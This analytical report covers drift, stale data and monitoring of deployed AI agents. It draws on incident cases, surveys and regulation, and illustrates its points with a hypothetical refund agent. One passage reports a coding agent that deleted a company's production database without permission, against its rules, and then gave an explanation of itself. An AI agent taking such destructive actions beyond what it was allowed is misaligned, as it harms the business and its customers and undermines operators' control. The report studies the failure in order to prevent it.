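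A United Nations fact-finding mission published its conclusions in September. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes its finding of reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Anzalone adds that the mission considered the building an intentional target and rejected the idea that missiles aimed at the base had hit it by accident. An intentional strike is consistent with outdated data, since an officer can deliberately target a building while believing it to be something else. The mission judged that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department said the report was not credible. *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (Rona, 2026) argues that the mission could have made a more convincing case.

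Satellite images that anyone can examine document the changes to the site, but the claims about bypassed warnings and expectations of Maven rest on unnamed officials. Many articles repeat the same CNN or Bloomberg reporting, so they do not independently confirm it.

### The PocketOS deletion, April 2026

PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's database during a routine task. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage. Rental companies lost access to bookings and customer records. PocketOS recovered the data two days later.

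The agent had been using login details that did not match what the system expected. According to the founder, Jer Crane, it later wrote that it had decided on its own to fix this by deleting the volume that stored the database. It added that nobody had asked it to delete anything, and that it should have asked first or found a non-destructive solution.

By this account, the agent had failed to verify that the owner wanted the deletion. Mallett mentions no outdated record, so this is a case of incomplete information rather than stale data. The article also leaves open whether the agent knew what the volume contained or whether a separate backup existed. A proper precondition check for a deletion would cover those facts as well as the owner's consent.

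The agent's rules prohibited destructive or irreversible actions without explicit permission, but they were instructions that the model could fail to follow. Jiang and colleagues likewise found that a warning in the prompt made no measurable difference to their browser agent. A control outside the model, such as a database host that refuses to delete a volume until a person confirms, would have worked whatever the agent did. The host could also keep deleted volumes for several days so that they could be restored.

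The source is weak because it is a short trade press article that relies on Crane's account and wrongly states that Anthropic operates Cursor. The agent's explanation is also poor evidence of why it acted, because a language model asked to explain a mistake produces a plausible explanation that may not match what caused the mistake. A log of the agent's tool calls would show what it had read before the deletion.

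### Zillow's home buying, 2021

The property website Zillow ran a business called Zillow Offers that bought, renovated and resold houses. Each offer depended on a forecast of what the house would sell for several months later, and market prices could move away from that forecast before the resale.

On 2 November 2021, Zillow reported that it had reduced the book value of its houses by about $304 million in the third quarter because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. It had bought 9,680 homes during the quarter and sold 3,032. The company announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that house prices had been much harder to forecast than the company expected, and that expanding further would make its earnings too volatile.

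Model drift could have caused such a loss, because a model trained on months of rapidly rising prices will forecast too high when the rise slows. But when Zillow stopped signing new purchase contracts for the rest of the year two weeks earlier, it cited a backlog of renovations and a shortage of workers. A backlog delays resale, so a forecast that was accurate for the planned sale date can be wrong by the actual one.

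The business could also lose money with a model that was right on average, because owners choose whether to accept. Suppose half of all offers are 5% too high and half are 5% too low. If 20% of owners accept the high offers and 5% accept the low ones, the company overpays on four out of five purchases, and its purchases are overpriced by an average of 3%. This loss occurs without any drift and grows as the company buys more houses.

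Zillow's results are good evidence of the size of its loss but not of the cause. Managers have reason to blame an unpredictable market rather than their own decisions about how much to bid and how fast to grow. Separating these explanations would require outsiders to have the forecast errors by date for all the houses Zillow made offers on, including those it did not buy. If errors grew across all of them, the model had probably drifted, but if errors were large only among the houses Zillow bought, homeowners' choices about whether to sell to it would be the better explanation.

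### What case reports cannot show

Like most incident reports, these do not include a count of safe actions. AWS does not say how many plans its Enactors had applied correctly. O'Connor writes that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. One of those strikes is a known error, but the error rate is unknown because investigators may have missed other errors. The UN mission also investigated a strike on a sports centre in the city of Lamerd.

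Without such counts, it is impossible to tell from incidents whether AI agents are more dangerous than the people or programs they replace. Suppose a company records ten wrongful deletions by agents and five by employees. If the agents made 10,000 deletions in total and the employees made 1,000, the agents' error rate is 0.1% and the employees' is 0.5%. If the agents made 1,000 and the employees made 10,000, the agents' rate is 1% and the employees' is 0.05%.

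Checks that work also seldom make the news, so the bypassed warnings at Minab do not show how often commanders heed such warnings.

Causes are hard to isolate because several safeguards fail in the same incident. At Minab, updating the database in 2019, checking recent images or responding to the alerts might each have prevented the incident. Investigators cannot restore one safeguard and rerun events as they could in an experiment, so they have to infer what would have happened. Operators could make this inference easier by logging every precondition check, including those that passed and those that people overrode, and what happened afterwards.

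## Surveys and guidance on how organisations monitor

An operator needs several kinds of monitoring, because each misses failures that another can find. For the shoe shop, five layers would cover most of the failures described so far: checks on incoming data, checks on inputs and outputs, comparison with outcomes, a log of the agent's actions, and rules that stop the agent. Published work seldom covers this much. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources and found none that covered monitoring of a whole system, from incoming data to effects on the business.

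### Checks on incoming data

The first layer tests data before the fraud model or the agent uses it. A freshness check measures the age of the newest data. A completeness check counts missing rows and values, and a schema check compares the data with a written description of the expected columns, types and permitted values.

At the shoe shop, a schema check would raise an alarm if the order table lost its column for returned parcels, or if somebody split the return reason "damaged" into two. A completeness check would flag a day with 400 orders instead of the usual 1,000. It would miss values that software had already replaced with zeros, so the shop should count missing values before the software fills them in.

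A freshness check should read the time of the newest order in a file, not the file's delivery time. If a feed freezes and delivers yesterday's orders again, the file still has today's delivery time. AWS's *AGENTREL05-BP03 Ground agent cognition in real information*, vendor guidance that also promotes AWS's own products, recommends recording when content entered the agent's document store and flagging anything older than a staleness threshold. This timestamp has the same weakness as the review dates at Minab, since somebody may have loaded an old fact recently.

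AWS gives no values for the threshold. If a fact changes at a constant rate λ and the operator accepts a probability p that it is out of date, the maximum age is −ln(1 − p)/λ. For a fact that changes 0.5 times a day on average and an accepted probability of 1%, the maximum age is 29 minutes.

AWS considers stored copies insufficient for prices, stock and system status, and advises that the agent query the authoritative source. The refund agent should likewise query the payment ledger directly. AWS also suggests that an agent whose lookup fails continue with the model's general knowledge and tell the user so. That may be acceptable for a question about shoe care, but general knowledge cannot show whether the shop has already refunded an order, so the refund agent should not pay if the ledger lookup fails.

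No check in this layer would have detected that honest customers had started ordering three pairs, because every record was fresh, complete and correctly formatted.

### Checks on inputs and outputs

The second layer consists of drift detectors. The shop could track the share of requests that arrive within three days of delivery, the fraud model's scores, and the share of requests that the agent refuses. If the three-pairs scheme raises the share of quick requests from 20% to 40%, refusals also double, and a week with 1,000 requests is more than enough to show it. A rise to 21% would usually go unnoticed, because chance alone moves a 20% share by more than 2.5 points in about one week in twenty.

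The refusal rate requires no labels, and any manager can understand it. But this layer can't show whether the refused customers are honest, and it misses concept drift that leaves the mix of requests unchanged. It also misses a double refund, since one extra payment hardly changes an average.

The shop should run each detector on past weeks without known changes before relying on it, because small batches can produce constant false alarms. It should also check each customer group separately. If refusals double from 20% to 40% in a group that makes 5% of requests, the overall rate rises only from 20% to 21%.

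### Comparison with outcomes

The third layer compares predictions with outcomes. The shop discovers a fraudulent refund when warehouse staff open a box and find the wrong shoes, but it learns little about the requests it refused. Naveed and colleagues list missing outcomes like these among the common problems in the field.

The shop could pay a random sample of the requests that the model would refuse and see what comes back. Suppose the model refuses 200 requests a week and the shop pays ten of them anyway. Under the old pattern, about seven of the ten would be fraudulent. If only one is, the pattern has almost certainly changed, since under the old pattern the shop would see one or none in only about 1 week in 7,000. While the old pattern lasts, this costs the shop about seven fraudulent refunds a week. The shop also has to wait for the parcels to arrive before it knows which requests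 were fraudulent.

A nightly comparison of the bank's payments with the list of orders also belongs in this layer. It would find the order that both the clerk and the agent refunded, but only after both refunds had been paid.

### A log of each action and the age of its facts

An ordinary log records what an agent did. To find actions based on stale data, the log also has to record which facts the agent relied on and when somebody or something last verified them. For the double refund, with the payment delayed in a queue until five, the entry could look like this:

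| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Refund the order |
| Fact relied on | Order not yet refunded |
| Source | Nightly copy of the order table |
| Source last matched the payment ledger | 02:00 |
| Decision | 15:00 (freshness gap: 13 hours) |
| Payment sent | 17:00 (execution gap: 2 hours) |
| Precondition check | None |

With such entries, the shop can list every payment based on a fact more than an hour old, including those that turned out to be correct. It can then compare error rates for old and fresh facts and estimate how quickly each kind of fact changes, which would help it set the staleness threshold.

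A log can also show that an agent reached a correct result in an unsafe way, for example by paying before it looked up the order. Naveed and colleagues treat agents' actions as a separate layer partly because a satisfactory final answer can hide such steps.

The log contains only facts that the agent looked up, so if the agent never checked whether the shoes had come back, the entry has no line about a return. The log also can't stop a payment unless a rule checks the log before the agent acts.

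### Rules that pause the agent or call a person

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends automated monitoring that can halt an agent or call in a person during a task. Partnership on AI is a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society, and the report's contributors include OpenAI and Microsoft staff. The report proposes three tests for how much monitoring an agent needs, the third of which concerns the agent's reach, which it calls "affordances".

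| Test | Needs stronger controls | Needs lighter controls | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Access to sensitive financial data, effects on health or safety | Scheduling, summaries | High, because it handles payment data |
| Reversibility | Payments, deletions, sent messages | Work in a test environment | Poor, because the shop may not get its money back |
| Reach | Free choice of tools, memory kept between sessions | Fixed tools and steps | Limited, unless it keeps notes on customers |

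The shop still has to turn these tests into rules, for example:

- If the payment ledger is unavailable, the agent makes no payments but continues to answer questions.
- Immediately before each payment, a program rereads the ledger and cancels the payment if the order already has a refund.
- A person approves any refund above €200 or to a new account.
- If the refusal rate on any day exceeds one and a half times its usual level, a person reviews a sample of refusals before the agent refuses anyone else.

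The second rule would have prevented the double refund, and the fourth would have alerted someone to the three-pairs customers soon after the scheme began. These rules block the action, unlike the advisory alerts that commanders reportedly bypassed before the Minab strike.

A human reviewer who sees the same outdated order table as the agent will approve the same mistake. Waiting for approval also lengthens the execution gap, so the program has to reread the ledger afterwards. If 10% of 1,000 weekly requests each need five minutes of review, the reviews take more than eight hours a week. Partnership on AI warns that poorly calibrated monitoring can overwhelm operators, miss critical failures, or add costs comparable to those of the agent itself.

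### What published work monitors most and least

Naveed and colleagues searched four academic databases, a preprint server and the first 200 Google results, and found 6,860 different items. They kept 60 after reading titles, abstracts and full texts, then added 34 by following citations. They excluded methods that practitioners had neither developed nor used, even if the methods did well on benchmarks. The final set contains 37 academic sources and 57 from outside academic publishing, mostly tool makers' websites (39) and preprints (16).

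The sources most often describe monitoring operational performance (such as speed, errors and cost), input drift, safety, and prediction drift. Concept drift appears least often, in two sources. This count may understate the attention it gets, because the review counts predictive performance separately, and many operators would notice concept drift through a fall in accuracy.

The review includes freshness only among the checks on incoming data. None of its 15 monitored properties is the age of the facts behind an agent's action. All the sources on monitoring how agents carry out tasks come from outside academic publishing.

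The review also compares how many sources report a problem with how many offer a method for at least part of it.

| Problem | Sources reporting it | Sources addressing part of it |
|---|---|---|
| Telling real drift from ordinary variation | 9 | 18 |
| Poor alerts and thresholds | 15 | 19 |
| Missing or late outcomes | 15 | 8 |
| Trade-offs such as coverage against cost | 19 | 9 |
| Unclear responsibilities and missing skills | 30 | 10 |

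The most common problem, reported in 31 sources, was finding which part of a system had caused a fault, and few methods help with it. Software usually detects problems and sends alerts, but people still do much of the work of choosing thresholds and investigating causes. Badly chosen thresholds lead to alarm fatigue, in which engineers receive so many needless alerts that they stop responding. More sensitive monitors can therefore add work without improving the response.

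There is little evidence of how well the methods work in practice. Of the 78 sources that present a method or tool, 45 report no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and 9 report tests in live production. Some tool makers give customer numbers instead. One says more than 4,000 teams use its tool, which shows that the tool is popular but not that it detects faults.

All these figures count sources, not organisations. A tool maker's website describes what the company sells, but its customers may leave many of the features switched off.

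### NIST's workshops and literature review

In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) describe the problems practitioners have with monitoring. They wrote the report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published it in March 2026 as AI 800-4. They held three workshops in April and May 2025, attended by 33 federal experts, 26 outside experts and 157 participants in a NIST consortium event. These figures add up to 216, but an appendix gives a total of more than 250. Nobody recorded the workshops, so the quotations come from notes. The researchers also reviewed 87 papers and sorted monitoring into six categories.

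| Category | What it monitors | Example at the shoe shop |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | How many refused customers were honest |
| Operational | Whether the service is consistent | Failed lookups in the payment ledger |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Whether clerks understand why the agent refused a request |
| Security | Attacks and misuse | Fraudsters repeating a story that worked |
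| Compliance | Laws, standards and rules | Whether refusals comply with consumer law |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Whether some groups get fewer refunds |

Rao and colleagues list drift among the functionality barriers to good monitoring. One participant asked how to detect when a model becomes stale, and another asked how a tighter loop between monitoring and intervention affects drift monitoring. The shop would face the second problem if it changed its refund policy after every alarm, because the next shift in requests could be a response to the new policy.

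A second barrier is missing ground truth, or reliable labels. Both the research that the report cites and the workshop participants raised this problem.

Fragmented logs are a problem in operational monitoring. When parts of a system run on different machines, engineers have difficulty combining the records, and communication delays prevent engineers from capturing the state of every agent at the same moment. At the shoe shop, the agent, the clerk's software and the bank each keep a log. If their clocks differ by a few minutes, the shop may be unable to tell whether the clerk's refund came before or after the agent's check. Naveed and colleagues recommend attaching a shared identifier to each request so that engineers can follow it through every component, although this would not correct the clocks.

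The NIST report describes drift as an obstacle, whereas the November review found more methods for detecting drift than complaints about it. These findings are compatible because most of the methods measure changes in data, while the participant who asked about stale models needed to know when a model had stopped working well. Rao and colleagues document such problems without prescribing methods or thresholds, and they list how often to monitor as an open question.

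### What practitioners report

Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, interviewed 18 engineers who ran models for uses such as chatbots, self-driving vehicles and finance. The engineers worked in a continual loop of collecting data, experimenting, evaluating models, and monitoring them for drops in performance. The study concluded that success depended on trying ideas quickly, validating them, and keeping track of versions.

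In *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, Shankar and Garcia (2024) had expected deployment to need less human supervision than earlier stages of the work, but the November 2026 review still found people configuring monitors and investigating alarms by hand. Basic records can also be missing. *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), which reports a survey of 91 practitioners in 11 countries, cites an earlier study in which the most prominent mismatch in production was a lack of runtime measurements, logs and user feedback.

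*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is based on 306 survey responses, 86 of them about systems in production or pilot use, and interviews with 20 teams. Of the 60 respondents who answered the question about deployed agents' autonomy, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes.

The paper also reports that 74% of deployed agents depend primarily on human evaluation, but only 31 people answered that question. Even if they were a random sample, the true share could be from about 57% to 86%, and they probably came disproportionately from the researchers' professional networks. Respondents could also choose more than one method, and 52% chose a language model as judge. The result therefore shows that human review is common, but not that it is each team's main method.

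In the interviews, every team that used a language model as judge also used human reviewers. The judge gave each response a confidence score, and experts reviewed the low-scoring responses and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. The random sample matters because the judge's high-confidence assessments can be wrong. Other teams restricted what their agents could do. For example, one agent writes bug reports for engineers but can't change the live system. For agents used in insurance, labels arrived late because feedback came only through later events such as financial losses.

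Most deployed agents would have time for a precondition check, because 66% of respondents said their system could take minutes or longer to respond. But some teams process requests in hourly or overnight batches, so facts may go out of date in the hours before the agent acts. These data are from 2025, and agents may now work longer without human intervention.

People can also be poor judges of an agent's work. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) compares three ways of deciding whether a deployed agent had completed its tasks. For one agent, the results were:

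| Reviewer | Tasks marked complete that really were | Completed tasks recognised | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 66.7% | 53.8% | 75.6% |
| People alone | 51.3% | 73.1% | 67.9% |
| People and model together | 71.4% | 76.9% | 82.1% |

Nearly half of the tasks that people alone marked as complete were incomplete. The combined review did best, but the paper gives no confidence intervals. The percentages match a sample of 78 tasks, of which the combined review would have judged about 64 correctly and the model alone about 59. If the sample was that small, the difference between the two could easily be due to chance.

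### Legal duties to monitor

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to carry out post-market monitoring. A provider is, roughly, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, monitoring means collecting and reviewing experience from the system's use to find any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. The provider must base the monitoring on a written plan, which is part of the system's technical documentation.

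The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. The dates now stand as follows:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Act's general date of application |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template |
| 2 December 2027 | Classification rules and main requirements apply to high-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment |
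| 2 August 2028 | The same rules apply to AI in the regulated products of Annex I, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The monitoring duty's starting date is less clear than the table suggests. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a regulation tracker, treats the duties to monitor and to report serious incidents as applicable since 2 August 2026 for products in Section A of Annex I. The amendment postponed only parts of Chapter III, and these duties are in Chapter IX. But the postponed parts include the rules that define which systems are high-risk. Until those rules apply, no definition in force classifies a provider's system as high-risk, so the monitoring duty probably has little practical effect before December 2027 or August 2028.

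Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. Because the exemption depends on the system's design, an old model can keep it even as conditions diverge from its training data. The shoe shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, because refunds are not among the uses in Annex III.

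The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including many that contain machine learning models. A significant change to a device normally requires a new submission, which could discourage a manufacturer from retraining a model that has drifted. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, allows the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer can then make the changes covered by the plan without a new submission.

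Under FDA guidance finalised in December 2024, such a plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. A manufacturer could, for example, get advance permission to retrain a model on data from new scanners if the new version passes specified tests. The plan is optional, and the FDA can require the manufacturer to notify it if the device does not work as intended under the plan. Separate rules require manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, but a slow loss of accuracy may go unreported if nobody connects it with harm to a patient.
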